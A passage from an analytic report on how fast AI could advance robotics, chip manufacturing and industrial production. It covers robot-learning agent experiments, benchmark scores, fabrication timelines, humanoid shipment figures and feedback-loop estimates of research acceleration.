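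The agents then experiment by themselves. They read research papers, change the training code, run the robots, study the recordings and copy useful changes from each other. They can use imitation, reinforcement learning, hand-written rules or a mixture. A limit on grip force makes a bad attempt stall instead of breaking something.

The four main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on the block, the pins and the zip tie. For the graphics card, they claim only a "high" success rate, which agents reached using notes from the pin task.

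The 99% success rate counts every run in which the robot completed the task within eight retries. With eight independent tries, a robot would need only a 44% chance of success on each to reach 99% overall. The real tries weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its last failure, and Xiao and colleagues argue that such recovery matters in practice. In tasks with a lot of contact, the reset routine also placed the robot just before the hardest step, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can find and fetch the parts.

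For the pins, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row. A controller with a true success rate of 94% would do that about once in 22 attempts, and the agents tested many controllers.

All three kinds of agent, running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed with a real block. People also still kept the stations running, and Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet.

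#### What each extra agent adds

The block task took about five hours with one agent and about two with eight. Techzine reports about three hours with four agents, in what appears to be the same test.

| Agents and stations | Time to reach the target | Speedup | Station-hours used | Time saved per added agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 1 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 3 hours | 1.7 | 12 | 40 minutes |
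| 8 | 2 hours | 2.5 | 16 | 15 minutes |

Between one agent and eight, each doubling of the fleet cut the time by about a quarter. If that continued, cutting the time from two hours to one would take nearly 40 stations. This estimate is rough because the times are rounded and come from one task. The pin task had a similar speedup, from more than an hour and a half with one agent to about 40 minutes with eight.

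Robots stand idle while their agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model. In a larger fleet, agents also spend more time summarising each other's work, and the cost of running the language models rises faster than the number of agents, especially between four and eight agents.

The uneven size of the improvements probably matters too. In one run on the pin task, the agents gained 10.8 percentage points by adding a penalty that kept the network close to the demonstrations while it practised. Later changes, such as adjusting how much data the network processed at once, added about one point each. More agents can find an idea like the penalty sooner, but once one agent has found it, the others mostly need to copy it.

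### RLE-Bench

ENPIRE's agents worked on a few tasks with equipment that people had prepared for them. RLE-Bench covers more of a robot engineer's job, though only in simulation. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-BENCH*, tested 11 models on 51 tasks in nine families. These are the scores of the two best models, out of 100:

| Task family | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control a kitchen robot, for example to open a fridge | 80.5 | 47.5 |
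| Write tools and a manual that let another agent do a new kitchen task | 86.2 | 74.6 |
| Solve physical puzzles, such as a small Rubik's cube with two arms | 80.3 | 79.3 |
| Train a humanoid to copy recorded movements | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Train small vision-language-action models | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| Locate a block that the robot's arm may hide | 71.3 | 60.7 |
| Empty a bin of metal brackets onto a conveyor | 92.6 | 68.6 |
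| Design one mobile base for three robot arms | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| Balance the weight of arms that people use to steer robots | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Overall | 73.4 | 64.0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 overall and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7. The other seven models scored below 40, including Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 24.3 despite being only about two months older than Opus 5. Most of these numbers are not success rates, because each family has its own scoring formula.

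The humanoid tasks are the clearest test of training in simulation. An agent had four hours and one graphics processor to teach a 29-joint robot a 20-second dance, fight, run, sprint, or fall and recovery. Ma and colleagues supplied a simulated environment and a basic reinforcement learning program. They tested the controller in a different simulator, with pushes, delays and changed terrain that the agent hadn't seen. Astra's robots stayed up 98.7% of the time on average, and their joints were typically 33 mm from their target positions.

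When the agents trained vision-language-action models, they prepared less well for unknown disturbances. Their final scores were within five points of their development scores when they could practise the test tasks beforehand. If the test added hidden disturbances, the final scores were 19 points below the development scores in one simulated environment and 41 points below in another. Several agents invented their own disturbances to practise on, but none eliminated the difference.

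#### The stage where every model scored zero

The mobile base had to carry any of three arms, reach 12 points on a shelf and hold a load there. All 11 models scored zero on static stability, which is worth 15% of the task and measures how safely the base stands without tipping. Ma and colleagues mention nine models in the text, but their detailed results show 11 zeros. Each base is scored on its result with the worst of the three arms, so a base that is stable with only two of them scores zero.

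A zero on the static test doesn't necessarily mean that the robot fell over. Astra's base earned 92% of the credit for working at the shelf, where tipping counts as a failure, so the static test probably requires a larger safety margin. The agents knew that stability mattered but didn't know how Ma and colleagues would test it. A human engineer in that position would normally leave a generous margin.

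### Unfamiliar objects and places

A robot that has trained on one task in one place may fail when either changes. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) reports 91% success on simulated tasks after training on them, but success rates were "still low" without that training, on new objects, scenes and a new robot. In real-world tests in *APT* (2026), π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, often confused objects of similar colour, such as an eggplant and a grape. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that such models are more sensitive to a moved camera than to different lighting.

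π0.7 does considerably better. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a large two-armed robot for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten very experienced operators, also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

A different approach gave the best results in November 2026. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, let a general-purpose AI model steer the robot itself. The model looks at the camera images, writes some code to move the arm, looks at the result and tries again. The team, at Apple, compared it with two specialised models on 12 tasks, using the same kind of arm and gripper:

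| Controller | Success in 108 real trials | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27.8% | 62 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 45.4% | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 280 seconds |

Opus 5.5 could restart the arm after a collision stopped it, while such a stop ended the specialised models' trials. Without restarts, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 87% of trials. The comparison also leaves out π0.7.

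A model's general ability seems to matter a great deal here. Using the same software on 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time. Bagherieh and colleagues trained neither model on the tasks, so this is some of the best evidence for direct transfer.

Opus 5.5 also improved with practice. On 42 harder two-armed tasks in simulation, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1% after at most 48 attempts per task. The model itself didn't change, but it kept notes and code from its attempts. Its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. In a mahjong task, for example, it compared pictures of a success and a failure and worked out that the tile had to be the right way up. Bagherieh and colleagues repeated the practice five times per task and tested the notes from the most successful run, so a single run would probably do somewhat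 worse. Even so, this is little practice for such a gain, and Cotra's argument depends on this kind of learning.

The main drawback is speed, since the robot spent three-quarters of those 280 seconds waiting for the model to reason. That delay may be acceptable for sorting tools, but a humanoid that is losing its balance can't wait. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using the slow model's experience to write or train faster controllers, which is the kind of work ENPIRE's agents do.

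### Brains or bodies

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful yet. In her debate with Lee, Cotra leans towards thinking that the main obstacle is the robots' AI, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing robots more valuable.

Lee places more emphasis on robots' bodies, including their durability and running costs. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. He doesn't think today's robots come close to matching the hand's sense of touch and control of force, or human balance.

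The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, arguing that no amount of spending on training will make today's humanoids dexterous. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, he reasons that the training data doesn't exist because robots lack the sensors to record what people feel when they handle things. Brooks also advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*).

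One way to separate the two explanations is to let a person steer the robot. Let H be a person's success rate at a task with their own hands, T the same person's rate when steering the robot, and A the rate of an AI controller on that robot. Then

H − A = (H − T) + (T − A).

H − T is the loss due to the body and the remote controls, and T − A is the loss due to the AI. When π0.7 folded shirts, T − A was only 0.6 percentage points. If people can nearly always fold a shirt by hand, H − T was almost 20 points. The operators were new to the robot, so some of that loss would disappear with practice.

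Apple's trials support Cotra's view, because success more than doubled when a new AI controlled the same type of robot. But the team designed the trial tasks for an arm with a two-fingered gripper. In simulation, where Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate, 77 of its 173 failures involved objects whose shape or weight the gripper couldn't handle. Another 44 came from faulty scoring. As the AI improves, the robot's hardware will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

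A good controller can also make up for some of a robot body's weaknesses. In one simulated trial, the AI couldn't grip a pomegranate, so it pressed the fruit against the wall of a crate and rolled it up and over the rim. ENPIRE's agents used the strain on the gripper's motor as a crude sense of touch to help detect when an object was slipping. This partly answers Brooks. Collier mentioned a similar reply, that other sensors could supplement touch as lidar supplements cameras in self-driving cars. Lee granted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people put bigger knobs on machines.

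Tasks that people do largely by feel, such as threading a nut onto a bolt they can't see, would decide the dispute. Practised operators and the best AI would both attempt them with the same robot hands. If the operators succeeded and the AI failed, Cotra would be right about those tasks. If both failed until engineers added better fingers or touch sensors, Lee and Brooks would be right. Cotra would also like to know whether $100 million could buy a truly good robot hand today. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which she would expect to fall as production grew.

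## Building, testing and repairing what has been designed

Premise 8 of the chain is that people or machines can build, test and repair designs fast enough that physical trials don't hold up everything else. This is doubtful for chips, because an advanced chip takes about half a year to manufacture and test, and about a year to reach customers, even when the design has no serious faults. A small robot takes hours to build, but finding out whether a robot lasts can take months. Humanoid robots are still too unreliable, or too limited, to do much of the building.

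### From tape-out to customers

After tape-out, the factory turns the layout into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of circuits. A set of masks for an advanced process often costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (Tom's Hardware). The factory then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into chips. Once the first chips have been packaged and tested, the design team switches them on and looks for faults.

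The durations of these stages come from the trade site EMSNow, the component industry's association ECIA, Tom's Hardware and SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022):

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Making a wafer | 12 weeks, or 14–20 for advanced processes |
| Final assembly and test | 4–8 weeks |
| Tape-out to production, if the first version works | 9–12 months |
| Perfecting the manufacturing process and raising output | about 24 weeks |
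| Building a new factory | 18–24 months |

Making the wafer for an advanced chip, then assembling and testing the chip, takes four to six and a half months in total. A report on Meta's AI chip gives a roughly similar three to six months for a typical tape-out (Taipei Times, 2025). Jalapeño took no more than seven months from tape-out to running in the laboratory.

Nvidia's Rubin platform took longer to reach customers. All six of its chips had reportedly taped out by August 2025 (TrendForce, *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears*, 2025), and they were back from the manufacturers by early January (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong*, 2026). Customers received samples in February and had to validate them before they could prepare to use the platform (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Nvidia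 began raising production in the spring and shipped the first racks for sale in August, a year after tape-out (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). Output then grew quickly, reaching more than 1,000 racks, or about 72,000 graphics processors, a month by December (박, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 2026).

Some of this time is physically unnecessary, because wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, jobs wait on average u/(1 − u) times as long as they take to process. Lowering use from 90% to 80% cuts the average wait for a one-hour job from nine hours to four, halving the total time for the step. But it also cuts the factory's output by 11%, which is expensive when customers want every chip it can make. Letting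 a few urgent wafers jump the queue is easier, so prototypes could move faster than ordinary production.

### If design took no time

Suppose a chip programme takes 24 months, with 18 months of design followed by 6 of manufacture and testing. If AI makes design s times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes

18/s + 6 months.

Making design ten times faster cuts the total to 7.8 months, an overall speedup of about 3.1 times. Making it instant saves only another 1.8 months, bringing the total to six months and the speedup to 4 times. Most of the benefit therefore comes well before design is fully automated.

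Six months after tape-out is enough for the first chips and some laboratory tests, but usually not for production. If this period lasts 12 months, as it did for Rubin, the original programme takes 30 months, and instant design would make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

The example also assumes that the first version works. It rarely does, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*, and each new version usually needs new masks and adds months to the schedule. Siemens EDA's survey put first-silicon success at 5%. Suppose instead that a team needs three versions. Each takes six months to make and test, and each of the two redesigns takes three months at today's speed:

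| Speed of design | One version is enough | Three versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 42 months |
| Ten times faster | 7.8 months | 20.4 months |
| Instant | 6 months | 18 months |

If AI designs ten times faster but fails as often as people do, the programme shortens from 42 months to 20.4, a speedup of about 2.1 times. If AI also gets the first version right, the programme takes 7.8 months, a speedup of 5.4 times. This exceeds the limit of 4 in the simpler example because AI now removes some manufacturing as well as design work.

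Faster design also makes careful checking more worthwhile. At ten times today's speed, a team could double its design and verification time by adding 1.8 months. A failed version would delay the project by 6.3 months, so the extra checking saves time on average if it prevents a failure in at least 29% of projects. At today's speed, the same checking would take another 18 months to avoid a nine-month delay. AI could therefore make first versions more likely to work even if its designs were initially no better than people's. It would still miss faults caused by physics that the simulators leave out.

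A company could also manufacture several designs at once. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of three worked. The company would have to pay for three sets of masks, though, and designs by the same agent would probably share some faults.

### Know-how in the factories

Lee's argument that chip factories depend on technicians' unwritten know-how is stronger the more sensitive manufacturing is to small mistakes. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and a chip works only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, 90% of the chips work. At 99.9%, 37% work, and at 99%, about one chip in 23,000 works. A technician who knows which setting prevents a rare fault can therefore be very valuable, even if the textbooks cover almost everything else.

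Cotra's first reply was that companies will have trained AI on this know-how. A factory's owner could do this with its own machines and records, without sharing its secrets. The layout experiments by Li and colleagues offer some support, since a weak model did far better once engineers had written down their methods. But a layout program responds to an agent the same way every time, while a factory machine's responses change as it wears and drifts.

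Her other reply was that AI will learn such jobs by reading and by trial and error, even if it does them badly at first. The 1,000-step example shows how expensive those early mistakes could be. Engineers can measure wafers between steps, so an AI system could learn from some mistakes before the chip is finished, but other faults appear only in the final tests.

Training AI on existing know-how seems the better answer for factories that already run well. A new manufacturing process has to be learned by trial and error, because nobody has the know-how yet. People take around 24 weeks to perfect a process, so AI could be useful here even if it took more than a few days.

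Under premise 8, AI can ask the technicians, so the question is whether their knowledge limits the building of more factories. Lee thinks it may. When Collier mentioned the shortage of trained people in the United States, Lee suggested that moving tacit knowledge from Taiwan could be the main difficulty in expanding there.

### Whether automation would pay

Collier pointed out that the financial case for automating a chip factory looks much stronger than the case for sidewalk delivery robots. Lee wasn't sure, because automation would save the wages of thousands of workers but he doubted it would make the factory run much faster. He assumed that machines already do most routine jobs there and that people remain mainly because the machines sometimes need fixing.

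Cotra replied that more profit would come from having more factories than from running each one faster. AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity, and she didn't think TSMC was expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expected. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but questioned whether automating physical work would help to build them.

Nvidia's sales since then support Cotra's view of demand. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Selling 1% more hardware at the same prices would have added about $1.2 billion, so a factory owner can justify a very expensive robot if it prevents even a small loss of output. But this doesn't answer Lee's question about what limits the number of factories.

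The debate lacks a good measure of how automated chip factories are. Cotra would like someone to list what people and robots each do at TSMC, and then do the same for the power stations and mines. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra and Lee would both expect that number to fall if her forecast is right, but specialised machines could do much of the work without humanoid robots.

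More processor factories wouldn't be enough either. Each Rubin rack contains 576 stacks of HBM4, a fast type of memory, so building 1,000 racks a month takes 576,000 stacks. If memory makers supplied only half that number, Nvidia could complete only half the racks, however many processors it had.

### Endurance tests

A robot prototype can show within minutes that it can do a job, but an endurance test is needed to show that it can keep doing it. The maker then has to show that the robot is safe around people, get whatever approval its customers or regulators require, and set up a production line. New factories generally take one to two years to build, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The time for safety approval varies with the machine and where it will work. Lee cites regulatory approval as one reason Waymo, which has working self-driving taxis, will need years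 to replace most human-driven taxis.

From 23 to 28 June 2026, the Chinese company Agibot ran eight robots around the clock on a tablet production line, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within 1 mm, and the company claims they sorted good products from bad without error.

This was a real factory job, but six days is too short to establish much about durability. Eight robots running around the clock for six days work 1,152 robot-hours. Even if none of them broke down, the usual rule of dividing failure-free hours by three gives 95% confidence only that they average more than 384 hours, or 16 days, between failures. Showing that a robot averages a year between failures would take 26,280 failure-free hours, which is about four and a half months for eight robots or 11 days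 for 100.

Testing more robots at once can shorten tests for failures that occur at random, but not for wear. A hundred new robots can run perfectly for 11 days, and then the same bearing can fail in all of them after six months. Engineers can speed up some wear tests with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they need to know that this produces the same failures as ordinary use. Even if AI can design a new joint in an hour, finding out how long the joint lasts may still take months.

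### Repair and cost

Lee's argument from repair starts with a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Forethought estimates that a humanoid robot costs roughly $30,000 to $150,000 and that an American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Suppose a $100,000 robot lasts five years and does the work of one such worker. Buying it costs $20,000 a year, which leaves $20,000 for repairs, electricity and supervision. If each repair costs $500, the robot can pay for itself if it breaks down monthly, which costs $6,000 a year, but it loses money if it breaks down weekly, which costs $26,000.

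Running the robot for three shifts a day instead of one triples the work it does. But if its parts wear out after a fixed number of operating hours, it also triples the repairs and shortens the robot's life to less than two years.

Lee thinks this is why simpler robots often beat more complex ones. A machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job more cheaply and break down less, as long as a person brings it a box of parts. He expects companies to keep automating 95% to 99% of a person's job and hiring someone for the rest. He cites Starship's delivery robots as machines that work but have remained a modest business.

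His Waymo example is more about reliability. He says that ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly. People tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which means one error in 10,000 cases instead of one in 100, but this turned out to be very hard to predict. Cotra can fairly reply that Waymo did get there, mostly through better software, so the example counts against quick success more than against eventual success.

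The cost argument is weakest where the robot's work is most valuable. Lee concedes that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. A chip factory might accept the same expense to keep its machines running, but a warehouse probably wouldn't.

### What humanoid robots do now

Companies made far more humanoid robots in 2026 than in any earlier year, although the counts differ a lot. The figures below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, IDC (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026):

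| Period | Humanoid robots | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 installed | Counterpoint Research |
| 2025 | more than 18,000 shipped | IDC |
| First half of 2026 | 19,100 shipped | Smart Analytics Global |
| First half of 2026 | more than 22,000 shipped | Counterpoint Research |
| First half of 2026 | more than 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies alone | A Chinese industry alliance |
| First three quarters of 2026 | more than 38,000 shipped | Counterpoint Research |

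Most of these robots are used for entertainment, research and collecting training data, which made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

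Smart Analytics Global reports a very different split, with industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Part of the difference may come from how commercial use is defined, since renting out dancing robots could count. Neither percentage measures how many hours the robots work or how often a person has to intervene.

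Counterpoint's third-quarter figures suggest that factory use of humanoid robots is still at an early stage. Most of the growth in shipments came from parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots could do the work, as ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in factories and warehouses in the first half of 2027. Shops are a harder test than a laboratory because the stock keeps changing and the robots have to work at all hours. The Chinese company Galbot has moved its humanoid pharmacy robots from trials to daily use.

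Robot factories can be highly automated without humanoids when the product and the factory suit specialised machines. The Japanese company FANUC, for example, has run an unlit factory since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots, as Toby Walsh writes in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). Walsh nonetheless describes robots as prone to breaking and expensive to maintain.

It is less clear which parts will limit humanoid production. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, so no shortage has stopped growth at a scale of tens of thousands of robots. Making millions would take far more motors, gears and batteries, and the suppliers would have to build factories too. When Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, Lee accepted that costs fall fairly predictably as output grows, but thought repairability might not improve on the same schedule. He expects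 it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

### People directed by AI

AI could avoid many of these problems by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra and Lee discussed. Forethought expects this to come before fully automated robot factories, because it requires better AI but not better robots. AI could also coordinate large projects this way. RoboBuilder was a small example, since people built the robots that its agents designed.

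Forethought tentatively estimates that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Change | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Individual workers become more productive | about 2 times |
| Firms become better run | about 3 times |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | about 2 times |
| All three together | about 10 times |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. The estimate is probably too high, because the first two gains overlap. The best firms are more productive partly because they have the best workers. They often have better machines too, which an earpiece can't supply. The last gain also requires millions of people to accept manual jobs. Lee, discussing a whole society run this way, hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

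For premise 8, what matters is which obstacles remain:

| Obstacle | If AI directs human workers |
|---|---|
| Robots' poor hands and balance | Removed, because people do the handling |
| Robots' breakdowns, price and small numbers | Removed for the same reason |
| Too few trained technicians | Much reduced, if AI can guide beginners |
| Unwritten know-how | Remains until AI has learned it |
| Weeks of wafer processing | Remain, because wafers wait for machines |
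| Building new factories | Faster where skilled labour causes the delay |
| Endurance tests | Remain |

AI-directed labour would therefore help most with construction, assembly and repair. In the 24-month chip example, suppose that packaging and laboratory tests take two of the six months after tape-out, and that better-directed workers halve that time. With design already ten times faster, the programme would shrink from 7.8 months to 6.8.

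## Whether each step speeds up the next

Better chips can run more AI systems, and those systems can help to design better chips. Premise 9, the last in the chain, is that loops like this make each step speed up the next. Researchers have useful data only on the loop within AI research, in which AI helps to improve AI. That loop is getting stronger but is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Machines that build more machines could multiply quickly without any new ideas, but only if robots can do nearly all of the work.

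### Forethought's three loops

Forethought separates three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else about AI except the computers it runs on. In the chip technology loop, AI researches and designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth before physical limits |
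|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | a trillion times |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | a million times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column is about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The chances assume that AI does all the work in the loop and that people do nothing to slow it, for example through regulation.

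Forethought expects AI companies to automate software first, because they can record their own work, generate their own training data, and benefit quickly from improvements. Chip technology would follow, and chip production would come last because it involves physical work throughout the supply chain. Even if AI took over software and chip research at the same time, software could go through about four cycles of improvement in the year that a new chip takes to reach customers.

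In this scheme, mechanical parts, robots and controllers (premises 5 to 7) affect AI progress mainly through the third loop, so AI could improve very quickly even if robots contributed almost nothing.

### The condition for acceleration

A loop accelerates if AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express this comparison as a number, r, which is how many times research output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people.

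Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to AI's capability. If r is 1.2, doubling the cumulative input multiplies capability by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but 2.3 times as much effort is available, so it takes only 0.87 times as long. In general, each doubling of input takes

2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, that is 1.15 times as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year, the fourth would take about eight months with an r of 1.2 and 18 months with an r of 0.8.

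Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count doublings of the software's capability instead of research input. The ratio is then 2^(1/r − 1), which gives different numbers but the same threshold, r = 1.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software first doubles within a month of full automation. With an r of 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but AI would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. By their very rough estimate, that is comparable to the recent pace of improvement from software and hardware together. An r above 1 can't last, because r must fall as a technology approaches its physical limits.

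### How large r is

Estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. Their preferred estimate for AI software as a whole is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate takes into account new capabilities as well as efficiency, and the limited computing power available for experiments.

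Part of the historical progress may have come from researchers having more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson adjust for this by assuming a fixed supply of computing power, which lowers their best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also get estimates both above and below 1, and warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. An even chance that software progress accelerates therefore seems about right. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

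For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with an r of about 5, based on how much computing power a dollar buys. They reduce it to 3 because researchers' thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs. They then double it because more computing power also lets companies train more capable AI, and cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. After also allowing for experts who think today's chip technology is near its limits, they conclude that r is "comfortably above 1".

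The 60% adjustment is the weakest part because it assumes that research labour can keep doubling while laboratories and equipment stay the same, with only a proportionate loss of progress. The loss could be much larger if new chips require more physical experiments.

Chip research keeps getting harder, but this is compatible with a high r, since each further doubling of research could still produce five doublings of computing power per dollar. Progress didn't accelerate, because the number of human researchers doesn't rise automatically when chips improve, whereas the number of AI researchers could.

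But r doesn't account for delays. Suppose a generation of chips takes 12 months to design and another 12 to reach data centres, and work on the next generation can't start until then. With an r of 3, design time would fall from 12 months to 3 and then to less than one, but each generation would still take at least a year. Growth would stop accelerating at about eightfold a year, unless AI shortened the delay or made each generation a bigger step.

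Davidson and colleagues add the r values of different loops, so two loops with values of 0.7 and 0.5 could accelerate together. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops' chances were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough by itself, and a 97% chance that at least one of the three was. Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower because the loops could share a weakness. For example, more computing power might not produce much more intelligence.

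### Machines that build machines

Doubling the number of robots should roughly double how much they can build, whereas adding researchers doesn't reliably produce proportionally more good ideas. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that this makes the case for self-improvement stronger for physical industry than for software. In a review of growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not.

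Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI would direct human labour, which would give a one-off gain. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories would make all the parts and machines needed for more robot factories, though no single robot would have to copy itself. In the third, nanotechnology would let very small machines build things atom by atom. Forethought expects these machines to multiply faster because small objects take less time to build.

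The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that autonomous factories could double it in about a year, using two methods:

| | From factories | From humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | In 2022, US manufacturers had about $2.10 of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they produced in a year | A $100,000 robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 |
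| First result | about 2 years | about 5 months |
| Reasons for a longer time | Human labour costs, slow construction | New factories, the expense of building them quickly |
| Reasons for a shorter time | Running day and night, better management by AI | No human office work to pay for |
| Final estimate | 1 year or less | about 1 year or less |

The robot does the work of six people because it runs three shifts and is assumed to be twice as productive as an average worker. The five-month figure leaves out repairs, which Lee considers one of the main obstacles. Forethought gives the humanoid method less weight.

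Growth would also speed up if robots got cheaper as more were made. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Forethought thinks robot costs are likely to halve after one to five. If it took three, each doubling of the robot stock would take 0.79 times as long as the one before, as if r were 1.33. If the first doubling took a year, the fourth would take six months.

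Forethought uses biology to estimate the maximum rate at which the robot population could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it thinks robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. This is weak evidence about industry, because rats only have to turn food into more rats, while industry also has to make equipment such as lathes.

### Binder's calculation

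Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each one holds. In his model, he replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can make like any other product. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their output.

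Suppose an economy makes 100 units a year of a single all-purpose product. It uses up 45 units as materials and energy and needs 10 to replace worn-out machines, which leaves 45 for expansion. If producing 100 units a year takes 65 units of machines, buildings and robots, the economy can grow at a rate of 45/65, or 69%, a year. With continuous reinvestment, its output doubles in a year.

Binder's answer for the real tables is also a doubling roughly every year. He then considers what might slow it:

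| Input or limit | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Robots and chips | Very little, even at ten times the cost |
| Construction delays | Output still doubles in well under two years |
| Minerals | Little, because mining is only about 1% of output |
| Oil | Cheap reserves run out once output has grown several-fold |
| Replacing fossil fuels | Doubling takes closer to two years than one |
| Reinvesting only half of output | Doubling takes 20 months |

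Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to work in extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The first doubling would take several years, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. In a simpler 71-sector model of this period, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

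Binder's and Forethought's estimates aren't independent, because Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its factory method and both assume AI that can control machines as well as people can do physical work. Binder argues that "hardware is not the bottleneck" because remotely operated machines have done skilled work for decades. Lee's and Brooks's doubts about robots' hands and sense of touch still apply to some jobs, although Binder expects companies to redesign jobs around simple grippers.

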